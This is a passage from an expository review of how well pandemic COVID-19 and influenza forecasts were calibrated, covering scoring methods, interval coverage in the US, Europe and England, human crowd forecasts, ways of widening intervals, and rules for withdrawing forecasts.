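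Scoring forecasts on a log scale causes problems when counts are near zero. Evaluators usually add 1 to every count because zero has no logarithm, but an interval that reaches down to zero can still get a huge width penalty. Evaluators must also take logarithms of the forecasts and observations before scoring them. Taking the logarithm of the finished score instead makes it improper, and in a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, forecasters then scored best by publishing intervals about 10% too narrow.

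Scoring forecasts on raw counts is better for a health service deciding where to send staff. Scoring them on the logarithms of those counts is better for judging whether a model captures transmission, and it gives more weight to the start of a wave, when numbers are low and a warning is most valuable. European case and death forecasts showed that model rankings can change noticeably between the two methods, so a forecasting hub should publish both sets of scores.

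### Judging only the surges

Scoring only the surge weeks to find out who saw a surge coming favours forecasters who always predict one. A forecaster who predicts 240 every week, with no uncertainty, gets a perfect WIS of 0 in surge weeks and 130 in ordinary ones. If 17.5% of weeks are surges, this forecaster averages 107 over all weeks, while A and B both average about 24.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) used 10,000 simulated outcomes to show that scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes can favor a worse forecaster. It compared an ideal forecaster, who used all the information available, with an "extremist", who added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. Both were evaluated with the continuous ranked probability score, which the WIS approximates. Lower scores are better. Over all outcomes, the ideal forecaster scored 0.46 and the extremist 2.05.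 Over the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist did better, scoring 0.79 to the ideal forecaster's 0.96.

When outcomes are hard to predict, an ideal forecaster often correctly gives an extreme outcome a low probability, then appears to have been wrong when it happens. Cases four weeks ahead are harder to predict than deaths one week ahead, so forecasts of them are more exposed to this problem.

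Lerch and colleagues recommend a threshold-weighted score. For each level above a chosen threshold, it compares the forecast probability of exceeding that level with whether the outcome exceeded it. The score includes every week, so it also penalizes false alarms. The ideal forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting all the weeks into surges and non-surges after the fact also biases the evaluation. It is safer to group weeks by something known when the forecast was made, such as whether cases were already rising. Separate scores for turning points are still useful for finding a model's faults, as long as the ranking of models uses every week.

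### Millions of scores, a few waves

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams, covering August 2020 to December 2021, a period with only a few national waves. A model that missed Delta's arrival was wrong in most states, at several horizons and for several weeks in a row, so these errors are closer to one mistake than to hundreds of independent ones.

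Averaging correlated scores, like averaging correlated models, adds little information. If the correlation between states is 0.5, scores for 50 states give about as much information as two independent scores. Ordinary significance tests assume independence, so they make differences between models look significant too often. The scoringutils guide by Bosse and colleagues suggests averaging all the forecasts made on one date before testing, which helps, but scores from neighbouring weeks are also correlated. A more cautious approach is to treat each wave as one independent observation. With three waves and two equally good models, one model will score better in all three a quarter of the time.

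We can use the pandemic record to separate good models from terrible ones and to show that a method worked across different countries and diseases, but not to rank the top five models precisely.

### Scores tied to a decision

The WIS is related to the costs of decisions based on a forecast. Suppose a manager pays C for each bed prepared and loses L for each patient without one. The manager minimizes average cost by preparing for the 1 − C/L quantile. If a missing bed costs 40 times as much as a prepared one, that is the 97.5% quantile, or 200 beds under forecast A and 300 under B. For this manager, B is cheaper once surges occur in more than about 6% of weeks. The break-even for the WIS is higher, at 17.5%, because the WIS averages over many different cost ratios.

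In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023) score forecasts on a different decision, how to share a fixed supply among places. Under a given forecast, the best plan gives every place the same probability of having enough. The score is the unmet need that perfect foresight would have avoided. In their example, a forecast leads officials to give 2 of 10 units to one place and 8 to another. The places turn out to need 1 and 10, so 2 units of need go unmet. Perfect foresight would still have left 1 unit unmet, so the score is 1. Doubling the forecast for both places would have led to the same split and score, because only the proportions matter.

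Researchers applied an allocation score to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's forecasts during the first Omicron wave, using a hypothetical supply of 15,000 units to divide among the states. For 3 January 2022, the model with the second-best weighted interval score of ten had the third-worst allocation score. It would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. Over 13 weeks, only the Hub's main ensemble did better than dividing the supply by population, and only its other ensembles came close.

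This test was hypothetical, and it treated each admission as needing one unit. The score also leaves out fairness, and it doesn't suit resources such as vaccines, which change how many people fall ill. But officials can understand the comparison with a population split, and it is a harder test than a flat baseline.

Gerding and colleagues acknowledge that their score was not proper as they used it, because the teams had not known about it when they submitted. A hub could fix this by announcing the decision in advance and collecting each team's proposed allocation. The scale, baseline and weeks used for scoring should also be announced in advance, because any of them can change which team scores best. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* fixed its evaluation rules before the forecasts came in, so nobody could choose a score to suit the results.

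## How well calibrated the short-term forecasts were

Most of the short-term forecasts that researchers later checked were overconfident. Outcomes fell outside the stated intervals too often, especially in weeks when the epidemic was growing fast or changing direction. How overconfident the forecasts were varied with what was being forecast, how far ahead, and whether the forecast came from one model or many.

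### US deaths

Cramer and colleagues scored 28 models that forecast weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead for the US Forecast Hub, including the Hub's ensemble and its flat baseline. The evaluation covered 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021, and included the first winter wave and Delta but not Omicron. The table gives state-level results for nine of the models; a lower relative WIS is better.

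| Model | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 90% | 53% | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 93% | 56% | 0.63 |
| Karlen-pypm | 86% | 47% | 0.64 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 52% | 22% | 0.75 |
| IHME-SEIR | 59% | 25% | 0.79 |
| Hub baseline | 88% | 51% | 1.00 |
| Covid19Sim-Simulator | 34% | 11% | 1.02 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 31% | 9% | 1.37 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 87% | 46% | 3.17 |

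The ensemble's 95% intervals missed 10% of outcomes, and the median model's missed 21%. Three models missed about two-thirds.

Good coverage and accuracy didn't always go together. USC-SI_kJalpha's 95% intervals contained barely half the outcomes, yet the model scored 25% better than the baseline because its central forecasts were close. Epiforecasts-ensemble1 had almost the same coverage as the baseline, but its score was three times worse, probably because a few of its forecasts were wildly wrong.

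The ensemble was consistently good, ranking in the top half of the models for more than three-quarters of the outcomes it forecast, although it produced the single best forecast less often than any other model. It was also the only model to beat the baseline in every location. Its advantage was largest in places such as New York and New Jersey, where its relative WIS was 0.4, and smallest in Vermont, Guam and the US Virgin Islands, where it was 0.9.

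The ensemble did less well at the worst moments. Its four-week forecasts had their highest error in early December 2020, as the winter wave climbed, and 15 of the 26 other models did better that week. Cramer and colleagues also examined states where death counts changed quickly during four waves, and found that forecasts were too low while deaths rose and too high while they fell. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes in North Dakota and Florida. They contained at least 95% in Louisiana and Michigan, but only because they were very wide.

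Across all teams, errors were about 76% larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead. The baseline's error nearly doubled, from an average WIS of 35.8 to 70.1, because a flat forecast goes out of date faster than one that uses recent cases. As a result, 11 models beat the baseline at one week and 19 at four. For most models, coverage hardly changed between one and four weeks, so their intervals widened about as fast as their errors grew and remained about as overconfident. Two teams also forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their errors were 2.9 to 4 times those at one week. Most of the increase came from underprediction, because the forecasts gave too little probability to a new rise.

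Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022), in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, checked 22 of the Hub's models separately, using four-week forecasts of deaths in 2021. They split each forecast distribution at its 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. With a calibrated model, outcomes should fall in the six resulting ranges 5%, 20%, 25%, 25%, 20% and 5% of the time. Many models had narrow intervals that often missed the outcome, and most did worse than the naive baseline.

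In the evaluation by Cramer and colleagues, by contrast, 18 of the 28 models beat the baseline. The longer horizon can't explain the difference, since more models beat the baseline at four weeks than at one. A more likely reason is that Colonna and colleagues' method puts calibration far ahead of precision, which favours the baseline's wide intervals, while the WIS lets an accurate central forecast make up for a narrow interval. The calibration test also treats weeks as independent, so it probably rejects models too readily. In both evaluations the intervals were too narrow, so a user who needs only a central estimate has more reason to trust the models than one planning for bad outcomes.

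### US cases

Case forecasts were clearly worse. Most of the 9.7 million forecasts in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* were for individual counties. Only seven models beat the baseline for states, and 11 beat it nationally. One team's 95% intervals contained as few as 23% of outcomes, and no team's 50% intervals contained more than 36%.

The 95% prediction intervals of one model, LNQ-ens1, contained the observed values at least 90% of the time at the county, state and national levels. The model combined three machine-learning models with weights that its developers chose by hand each week. Its submissions to the Hub ended before Delta took over, so we don't know how well it would have performed in the two most difficult waves.

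Coverage of the other models' 95% intervals fell below 50% during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020 even the ensemble's one-week intervals contained the outcome in fewer than half of the states and territories. In December 2021 the ensemble's error was the highest of the whole period, and reported cases fell outside its 95% intervals in most places at every horizon from one to four weeks ahead. The CDC stopped posting the forecasts that month.

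The evaluation used estimates of R to sort weeks into rising, peaking, falling and low phases. It counted a forecast as predicting a rise if the forecast gave at least a 75% chance of one. Most forecasts predicted neither a rise nor a fall. Predictions of a rise were most common for weeks when the epidemic was peaking, which means teams had recognised the growth and projected it to continue just as it ended.

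In rising and falling phases, the flat baseline scored better than most teams only because its intervals were wider, since its central forecast was bound to be wrong. Reporting problems don't explain the teams' poor results, because removing weeks with revised or anomalous counts left those results essentially unchanged.

Forecasts were also less accurate, relative to the baseline, for small counties than for large counties and states. In a small place, cases from a chance event, such as an outbreak in a care home, make up more of the total. This makes case forecasts less useful for local decisions, where they would otherwise help most.

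### Why deaths were easier

Recent cases help predict deaths. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) ran two simple models of deaths in the winter of 2020–21. One estimated R from past deaths and held it constant. The other multiplied reported cases by a fatality ratio and allowed for the delay between a positive test and a death. Two weeks ahead, the deaths-only model's WIS was 1.79 times that of an ensemble of other teams' models, and the case-based model's was 1.22 times. The case-based model did worse three and four weeks ahead, because it had to rely increasingly on forecasts of cases rather than reported ones. The comparison covers only two countries and less than three months.

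*Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) gives three more reasons why deaths were easier to forecast than cases. An infected person typically infects others within a week, so a case forecast more than two weeks ahead is valid only if transmission and testing both hold steady over several rounds of infection. Death reports had fewer errors and needed fewer later corrections than case reports. Deaths among people infected in the same week are spread over time, which smooths the death counts.

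To see the effect of smoothing, suppose a country has 10,000 cases a week, 1% of which are fatal, with the deaths spread evenly over the following four weeks. It then has 100 deaths a week. If cases jump to 20,000 for one week and fall back, weekly deaths rise to 125 for four weeks. A forecaster of cases has to predict a doubling and then a halving, while a forecaster of deaths has to predict a 25% rise and can see the extra cases before the deaths occur.

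Deaths are predictable because they lag infections, but the same lag makes forecasts of deaths less useful. By the time forecast deaths start to rise, the infections causing the rise have already happened, and it is too late for a government to prevent them.

### Germany, Poland and the rest of Europe

Thirteen teams took part in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, forecasting weekly cases and deaths for ten weeks from 12 October 2020. The study focused on forecasts one and two weeks ahead, which new restrictions affect least. The table shows how often the outcome fell inside the median ensemble's prediction intervals.

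| Target | 95% interval, one week ahead | 95% interval, two weeks ahead | 50% interval, one week ahead | 50% interval, two weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, Germany | 9 of 10 | 7 of 9 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 9 |
| Deaths, Germany | 8 of 10 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 9 |
| Cases, Poland | 9 of 10 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 9 |
| Deaths, Poland | 10 of 10 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 9 |

Across all rows combined, the 95% intervals contained the actual outcome 90% of the time at one week ahead and 81% at two weeks. Coverage of the 50% intervals fell from exactly 50% to 28%. No single row is strong evidence, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have 7 or fewer of 9 outcomes fall inside its 95% intervals about 7% of the time. Most of the individual models were more overconfident than the ensemble, and in almost every week at least two models had 95% intervals that barely overlapped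 or did not overlap at all.

The main failure in forecasting cases came in early November 2020. Germany began a partial lockdown on 2 November and tightened its testing criteria on 11 November. Cases levelled off, but many models, and the ensemble, kept forecasting increases. Almost no model was meaningfully better than a flat baseline at forecasting cases more than one or two weeks ahead. However, the baseline was unusually hard to beat because German cases were flat for about half the period.

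Forecasts of German deaths failed for a different reason. In late November and December, most models predicted too few deaths because they did not account for age. Total cases had plateaued, but cases among the oldest people kept rising. Suppose a country has a steady 100,000 cases a week, and the disease kills 10% of infected people over 80 and 0.2% of everyone else. If the over-80s' share of cases rises from 10% to 15%, weekly deaths rise from 1,180 to 1,670. A model that uses only total cases would predict no change in deaths.

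The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub applied the American format to 32 countries. Sherratt and colleagues evaluated 29 models and the hub's ensemble from 8 March 2021 to 7 March 2022, a year that included the Delta and first Omicron waves. The ensemble scored better than 83% of the individual models' results for cases and 91% for deaths.

| Ensemble's median relative WIS | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
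|---|---|---|
| Cases | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Deaths | 0.69 | 0.76 |

For cases, the ensemble's advantage over a flat-line forecast had mostly vanished by the fourth week. Its case intervals had about the right coverage one week ahead and became increasingly overconfident after that. For deaths, its 95% intervals were well calibrated from one to four weeks ahead, and its 50% intervals were slightly too wide for the nearest weeks. Sherratt and colleagues advise users to put more weight on forecasts of deaths than of cases beyond two weeks. They removed forecasts made around data points that were later revised by more than 5%, so real-time performance was probably somewhat worse than these scores. Even with those forecasts removed, the longer-range ones failed when trends changed, especially when a new variant was spreading.

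### England

Manley, Bayley and colleagues (2024), in *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions*, scored England's medium-term projections from November 2021 to December 2022 as forecasts, although they were not meant as forecasts. Scoring them this way is fair for this period because England had few legal restrictions left to change and lifted the last of them in February 2022.

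University and government teams submitted projections of hospital admissions, occupied beds and deaths, usually four to six weeks ahead. The organisers combined them with equal weights in a linear opinion pool, whereas the American and European hubs combined theirs quantile by quantile.

The pool had the best overall coverage of any projection of admissions at both the 50% and 90% levels, and its coverage was closest to the stated level about a week ahead. Its intervals for deaths were too wide, a rare case of underconfidence among pandemic forecasts. The individual models with the narrowest intervals for admissions, from Manchester, Imperial and a joint team from Public Health England and Cambridge, also had the lowest coverage. Pooling therefore fixed much of the calibration problem, but its intervals were wider than most teams' own.

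All the models overpredicted hospital admissions more often than they underpredicted them, mostly around peaks. The largest errors came on 5 January 2022, just after the first Omicron wave had peaked. At that time, projections ran only two weeks ahead because the modellers considered longer ones too uncertain. Admissions then rose and fell repeatedly through 2022, and no model captured this cycle.

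### Forecasts made by people

Forecasts can also come from asking people directly instead of using a model. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public, nearly all between 7 and 12 April 2020. The experts were mostly statisticians, modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists. Each person answered four questions about the state of the pandemic at the end of the year and, for each, gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

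| Question | Experts' median | Public's median | Outcome | Experts whose range contained it | Public whose range contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.55 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections in the UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |

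The experts did much better than the public, even the quarter who scored highest on a numeracy test, but their ranges were still far too narrow. The forecasts looked almost nine months ahead, and every respondent was guessing the same four numbers about one pandemic, so even a forecaster who is well calibrated over many questions could miss all four. The last three outcomes are also estimates, based on fatality rates calculated by Imperial College. The survey is better evidence that experts as a group underestimated how bad the autumn could be than that each of them was habitually overconfident.

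In the United States, McAndrew and Reich ran 13 surveys of infectious disease modellers from February to May 2020 and averaged their probabilities with equal weights (*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2022). Few forecasts from computational models were being published at the time, and expert judgement could fill the gap because it doesn't need a long series of data. The surveys produced forecasts specific enough for others to check later.

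Later work compared human forecasts directly with models. From October 2020 to March 2021, Bosse and colleagues collected weekly forecasts for Germany and Poland through a web application, where participants adjusted the centre and width of a distribution on a chart. For cases two weeks ahead, the crowd's average weighted interval score (WIS) was 11% lower (better) than that of an ensemble of the other teams' models. For deaths, it was 26% higher (worse).

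Human forecasters adapted faster than the models when German cases levelled off in November, perhaps because they knew about the partial lockdown and the new testing rules. They had no comparable advantage in forecasting deaths, which largely means applying a delay and a fatality ratio to known case counts, something computers do better.

The crowd's intervals were very narrow. Two weeks ahead, the 50% and 90% intervals for cases contained 36% and 55% of outcomes. Four weeks ahead, they contained 5% and 38%, because participants barely widened them for the longer horizon. The crowd still scored better on cases because its central forecasts were closer, and wider intervals would probably have improved its score further.

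The crowd typically had six forecasters per target. Most participants submitted just once, and the only two who took part every week helped write the study. The ensemble the crowd competed against averaged only about five models.

A larger UK contest gave a less clear result. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, ran it from 24 May to 16 August 2021, which included the sudden July downturn. The crowd's forecasts were about as good as the European hub ensemble's for both cases and deaths, although the result depended on details of the scoring. Some participants forecast R instead, and a model converted it into cases and deaths. This worked about as well for cases and worse for deaths. Self-described experts were better calibrated than other participants on cases but not on deaths.

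A US comparison tested forecasters from the public platforms Metaculus and Good Judgment Open against an ensemble of models, with 22 to 61 people active at a time. According to the paper on the UK contest, the forecasters matched the ensemble on cases and did worse on deaths. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* draws a similar conclusion from earlier comparisons, and adds that limiting the crowd to self-declared experts didn't change it.

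Human forecasts are a useful addition to models' case forecasts, especially when a policy has just changed and the data don't yet show the effect. Adding the crowd's forecasts to the German and Polish ensemble improved its case forecasts at every forecast horizon. But on this record, there is no reason to trust people's prediction intervals more than models'.

### Why the intervals were too narrow

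Across these evaluations, forecasts were too low while the epidemic was growing and too high while it was shrinking. Prediction intervals for cases were less well calibrated at longer horizons, and combined forecasts were better calibrated than most of the individual models in them. One explanation is that the intervals left out structural uncertainty, because many models assumed constant behaviour, a single variant or a single age group.

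If this is right, combining models with different assumptions should improve coverage, and it did. For US deaths, the ensemble's 95% intervals covered 90% of outcomes, compared with 79% for the median model. England's combined forecasts also had better coverage than the individual models in them. Intervals based on past errors should also do well, because past errors include the effects of everything a model omits. The Hub's baseline set its intervals that way, and only three of the other 27 death models had higher coverage.

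Combining models could not account for a possibility that all of them left out, and coverage of the US case ensemble still fell below 50% in November 2020. The problem was not limited to formal models, since the crowd forecasts for Germany and Poland used none and were more overconfident than the ensemble they were compared with.

The other explanation for poor coverage during waves is that turning points are rare. Cramer and colleagues point out that trends continue, or change only slightly, in most weeks. The poor coverage could then be another case of the forecaster's dilemma, in which even well-calibrated forecasts look bad when evaluated only on surprising outcomes.

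Under this explanation, coverage over the whole record should be about right, because the quiet weeks make up for the turbulent ones. Suppose a model's 95% intervals contain 95% of outcomes in quiet weeks and half of them in turbulent weeks. The death ensemble's overall coverage of 90% would then require about nine of the 79 weeks (11%) to be turbulent. The median model's 79% would require about 28 (36%), too many to call rare. If the intervals contained more than half of outcomes in turbulent weeks, even more of those weeks would be needed. Rare surprises could explain much of the ensemble's shortfall, but the typical model must have been overconfident in ordinary weeks too.

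Turning points also affect more forecasts than one might expect from a chart. Admissions in England peaked around 1 January, 28 March, 10 July and 4 October 2022. With a trough between each pair of peaks, the epidemic turned about every six or seven weeks, so most four-week projections crossed a turn. A projection that continued the current trend was therefore usually wrong about the direction by the end of the four weeks.

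Forecasts miss some turning points only because of how the models are built. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, the follow-up to the preregistered study, covered January to April 2021, when restrictions were fairly stable. Many models beat the baseline up to four weeks ahead, but they had trouble predicting the rebound in March, when the Alpha variant spread.

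Suppose a country has 900 weekly cases of an old variant, shrinking by 10% a week, and 100 of a new one, growing by 30% a week:

| Week | Old variant | New variant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 729 | 169 | 898 |
| 4 | 590 | 286 | 876 |
| 6 | 478 | 483 | 961 |

In week 2 the total is falling by about 4.5% a week, so a model of total cases would predict about 750 for week 6. A model that tracks the variants separately would predict 961 from the same data, with no change in behaviour or policy. Laboratories' sequencing data could have shown each variant's share of cases. But no data on infections could have revealed the German partial lockdown in October, so a forecaster would have had to estimate the chance of a political decision.

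Missing structural uncertainty therefore better explains why the typical model's intervals were too narrow, while the rarity of turning points mainly explains why the problem was hard to learn from. A team that tunes its intervals on ten calm weeks will make them too narrow, however careful it is. Setting the width from the model's own past errors, which helped with nowcasts, should help here too if those errors cover at least one complete earlier wave. This would have widened most of the intervals in these evaluations, though it would have made some too wide in quiet weeks. It would probably not have been enough in December 2021, because Omicron spread far faster than Delta had.

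## Correcting, flagging or withdrawing a forecast

Forecasters who find that their intervals are too narrow can widen them, attach a warning or stop publishing. Widening is the natural first step because it keeps the forecast in use and needs only a record of past forecasts and outcomes.

### Widening intervals by past errors

Suppose a team publishes 80% intervals for weekly hospital admissions two weeks ahead and has nine past forecasts to check. For each one, it calculates a stretch factor, the number by which it would have had to divide the lower limit and multiply the upper limit for the interval to just reach the outcome. A factor above 1 means the outcome fell outside the interval. The nine factors, from smallest to largest, are 0.85, 0.88, 0.90, 0.93, 0.95, 0.98, 1.08, 1.20 and 1.45.

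Only six of the nine outcomes fell inside their forecast intervals, which is 67% coverage. The team takes the eighth-smallest factor, 1.20, then divides the next forecast's lower bound by it and multiplies the upper bound by it, so an interval of 1,000 to 1,500 becomes 833 to 1,800.

Stretching the interval by the eighth-smallest of the nine past factors gives it an 80% chance of containing the outcome, if the next forecast resembles the past nine. The next forecast's factor is then equally likely to land in any of ten positions among theirs, and eight of those positions lie below the eighth-smallest factor. Statisticians call methods of this kind conformal prediction. Under the same condition, the 80% chance holds even if the team's model is badly wrong. A 95% interval needs at least 19 past forecasts, and with exactly 19 the correction is the largest factor, so one unusual week can determine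 the interval's width.

Another approach estimates the spread of outcomes directly. In *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting*, Murph, Gibson and colleagues (2025) placed a negative binomial distribution around each central forecast μ. Its variance is μ + μ²/r, and they estimated a separate r for each horizon from recent data. For a forecast of 1,000 admissions, r = 100 gives a standard deviation of about 105, and r = 10 gives about 318. Their method scored better than 76% of the US Forecast Hub's models in a retrospective test on the early pandemic. The method also produced its own central forecasts, so the score doesn't show how much the intervals contributed.

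### Why the correction fails at the next surge

The nine forecasts in the example came from fairly quiet weeks. Suppose a new variant then makes admissions grow by 50% a week from 1,225, while the team's model still forecasts little change. Two weeks later there are about 2,760 admissions, far above the stretched limit of 1,800. The team would have needed a stretching factor of 1.84 to cover that number.

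The team learns this only after two weeks, and adding one such miss to the record raises the correction to only 1.45. A second miss, a week later, raises it to 1.84. If the model keeps making the same error, the team will by then have published three forecasts that were still too narrow. After the wave, the large factors stay in the record and make the intervals too wide.

Adaptive versions react faster by changing their target coverage. A team that wants 80% coverage might raise its target by four percentage points after every miss and lower it by one after every hit. Four hits then cancel one miss, so long-run coverage settles near 80% whatever the epidemic does. But coverage can also average 80% when forecasts are overcautious in summer and overconfident in winter.

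The same problem appears in real influenza forecasts. The flat baseline in FluSight, the CDC's influenza forecasting hub, works like the COVID-19 Hub's and bases the width of its intervals on all earlier week-to-week changes in the same place. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, found that the baseline's four-week 95% intervals contained 82% of outcomes in 2021–22, a late season of low severity. Coverage dropped to 70% the next season, which started early and peaked at 26,600 national admissions a week in December.

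A separate record of forecast errors from weeks when admissions were already rising would help once a wave is under way, but not with the forecast made just before the rise.

### Retraining and testing the repair

An ensemble can also improve its coverage by giving more weight to models that have recently done well. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) applied the Forecast Hub's weighting formula to three influenza seasons, training on the previous two, four or six weeks. For state forecasts, the 95% prediction intervals of all 18 weighted ensembles, six per season, had coverage closer to 95% than those of the unweighted median.

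The gains in accuracy were less dependable. A weighted median trained on six weeks was more accurate than the unweighted median in the first two seasons but less accurate in 2024–25, when admissions had several peaks. In the national forecasts for 2022–23, weighted means scored 2.3 to 3.6 times worse than the unweighted median. Frutos and colleagues suggest keeping the unweighted median until one weighted method is consistently better.

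All such repairs need testing on past epidemics, and the tests are fair only if they use the data as first published. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* shows how much this matters. Its system, ERA, uses a language model to write forecasting programs and a search procedure to improve the best-scoring ones. Its average WIS on COVID-19 admissions in 2024–25 was 26, compared with 29 for the hub ensemble.

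Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, traced virtually all of this 11% gain to ERA's use of corrected counts, when the hub's teams had seen only the first reports. The two forecasts were equally accurate when the latest count later changed by 1% or less, but ERA scored 31% better when it changed by more than a quarter. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for a fifth of the total difference.

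The same data leak makes corrections that widen prediction intervals too small. Errors from a model run on final data leave out the mistakes caused by incomplete reports. A team should calculate its widening factors from forecasts it published, or rerun the model on archived copies of the data as they stood at the time.

### How the US withdrew its case forecasts

The CDC began posting the Forecast Hub's combined case forecasts on 6 August 2020, and they also appeared in government situation updates. The agency monitored their coverage in real time. In November 2020, even the one-week intervals missed the outcomes in most states, but the CDC kept posting the forecasts for another 13 months.

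The official ensemble first shortened its horizons in the week of 27 September 2021, when it dropped case forecasts beyond one week and admissions forecasts beyond 14 days. According to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub website, past forecasts had been fairly reliable at the remaining horizons. The Hub continued to produce a four-week ensemble, which it labelled as research and not intended for public health decisions. The CDC also regularly reset the horizons for hospital admissions forecasts according to recent performance.

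Dropping the longer horizons was sensible, but the one-week case forecast remained, even though it had already failed in a surge, and it failed again during Omicron. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021, after what *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* calls repeated periods of low coverage. The Hub kept collecting them until February 2023, so researchers could still study how the models behaved during Omicron.

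### A pause for small numbers

SPI-M-O paused some of its projections on 26 May 2021 because counts had become so low in parts of the UK that they were difficult to project. It paused projections of deaths in Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and every English region, and of admissions in Northern Ireland. Instead, it gave a consensus view that these numbers would remain very low for four weeks. It continued to project deaths for England as a whole, and admissions everywhere except Northern Ireland.

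Chance dominates when weekly death counts are small. If a region's underlying death rate is constant, 12 deaths over two weeks will split at least as unevenly as four and eight about 39% of the time, but a trend model would treat a rise from four to eight as a doubling.

The pause was therefore reasonable, but the replacement was weaker than it needed to be. "Very low" is still a forecast, but nobody can score it without a number. SPI-M-O could have given an upper bound and a probability, such as a 95% chance of fewer than 20 deaths a week.

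### What users lose, and what warnings can do

A hospital manager who prepares for the upper limit of a well-calibrated 95% interval will run short about one week in 40. If coverage falls to 50% and nearly all the misses are above the interval, as tends to happen while a wave is growing, the manager will run short about every other week. Withdrawing the forecast helps only if the manager then prepares for something worse than its upper limit. Many people would probably assume instead that next week will look like this one.

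The case ensemble scored better than the Hub's flat baseline, which assumes that cases stay at their current level, in rising, peaking, falling and quiet phases alike. The withdrawal therefore removed a forecast that was more accurate than the obvious substitute, assuming no change. The best argument for the CDC's decision is that the official label made bad intervals look trustworthy, including to people who used them to judge their personal risk. In 2020, much wider intervals might have been a better remedy than withdrawal. But in December 2021, intervals wide enough to allow for Omicron would have been little use for planning, and scenarios suited the question better.

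Forecasts of admissions and deaths continued, which also limited the loss. Neither could replace an early signal, so *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* recommends reading forecasts alongside current cases, admissions, deaths and estimates of R.

Adding a warning leaves the forecast in place, and a specific warning is more useful than a general one. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 5, 2025* (2025) predicted 7,300 to 33,000 admissions for the week ending 22 March and cautioned that ensembles "may not reliably predict rapid changes in disease trends". That caution applies every week, so it doesn't help readers identify the weeks when the forecast is less reliable. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) is more useful because it lists the places where low hospital reporting could affect the forecast, including Texas and the country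 as a whole, so readers know which charts to distrust.

Forecasters can also change what they predict. In 2022–23, FluSight added an experimental target, the probability of a rise or a fall. Mathis and colleagues think this may preserve information that an ensemble of counts blurs when models disagree about the timing of a peak. *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* (Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues, 2026) uses Google searches and epidemiological data to predict the timing of outbreaks. But direction can be hard to forecast too. The pandemic case models predicted rises most often when cases were about to peak.

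### Rules for withdrawal

A hub should publish its withdrawal rules before a wave starts, so that nobody has to invent them under pressure or can drop a forecast because it is unwelcome. The cases above suggest rules like these, with thresholds that are a matter of judgement:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| At any horizon, 95% intervals contain fewer than 80% of outcomes across states for two weeks running | Widen the intervals and publish the recent coverage beside them |
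| Coverage stays below 80% for another four weeks, or the ensemble scores worse than the baseline over 12 weeks | Stop publishing that horizon, but keep collecting forecasts |
| One-week coverage is below 50% for two weeks running | Stop publishing every horizon for that target |
| A faster variant appears, or testing or reporting changes in a way the models omit | Warn users at once and publish no more than two weeks ahead |
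| Expected counts are below about ten a week | Replace the curve with an upper bound and its probability |

The rule about new variants applies before scores are available, because a four-week forecast can't be scored for four weeks. SPI-M-O came close to following this rule during Omicron, when it warned users about the variant and later shortened its projections to two weeks.

The 50% rule would probably have ended the US case forecasts in late 2020. It requires two bad weeks because withdrawing a forecast after one would be too hasty. The FluSight ensemble's coverage for one-week forecasts fell to 29% in one week of November 2022 but was 86% over the season, and the ensemble did at least as well as the baseline in every state. When the failure is real, waiting for a second bad week means publishing one more bad forecast.

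Before reinstating a withdrawn forecast, the hub should test the repaired method on the last surge, using the data as first published. A few weeks of good forecasts are not enough, because even a poor model can be accurate in summer.

### Has calibration improved?

For influenza, it has. The FluSight ensemble's four-week 95% intervals contained about 83% of outcomes in 2021–22 and 78% in 2022–23. Frutos and colleagues give coverage for later seasons, averaged over the current week and the three that follow:

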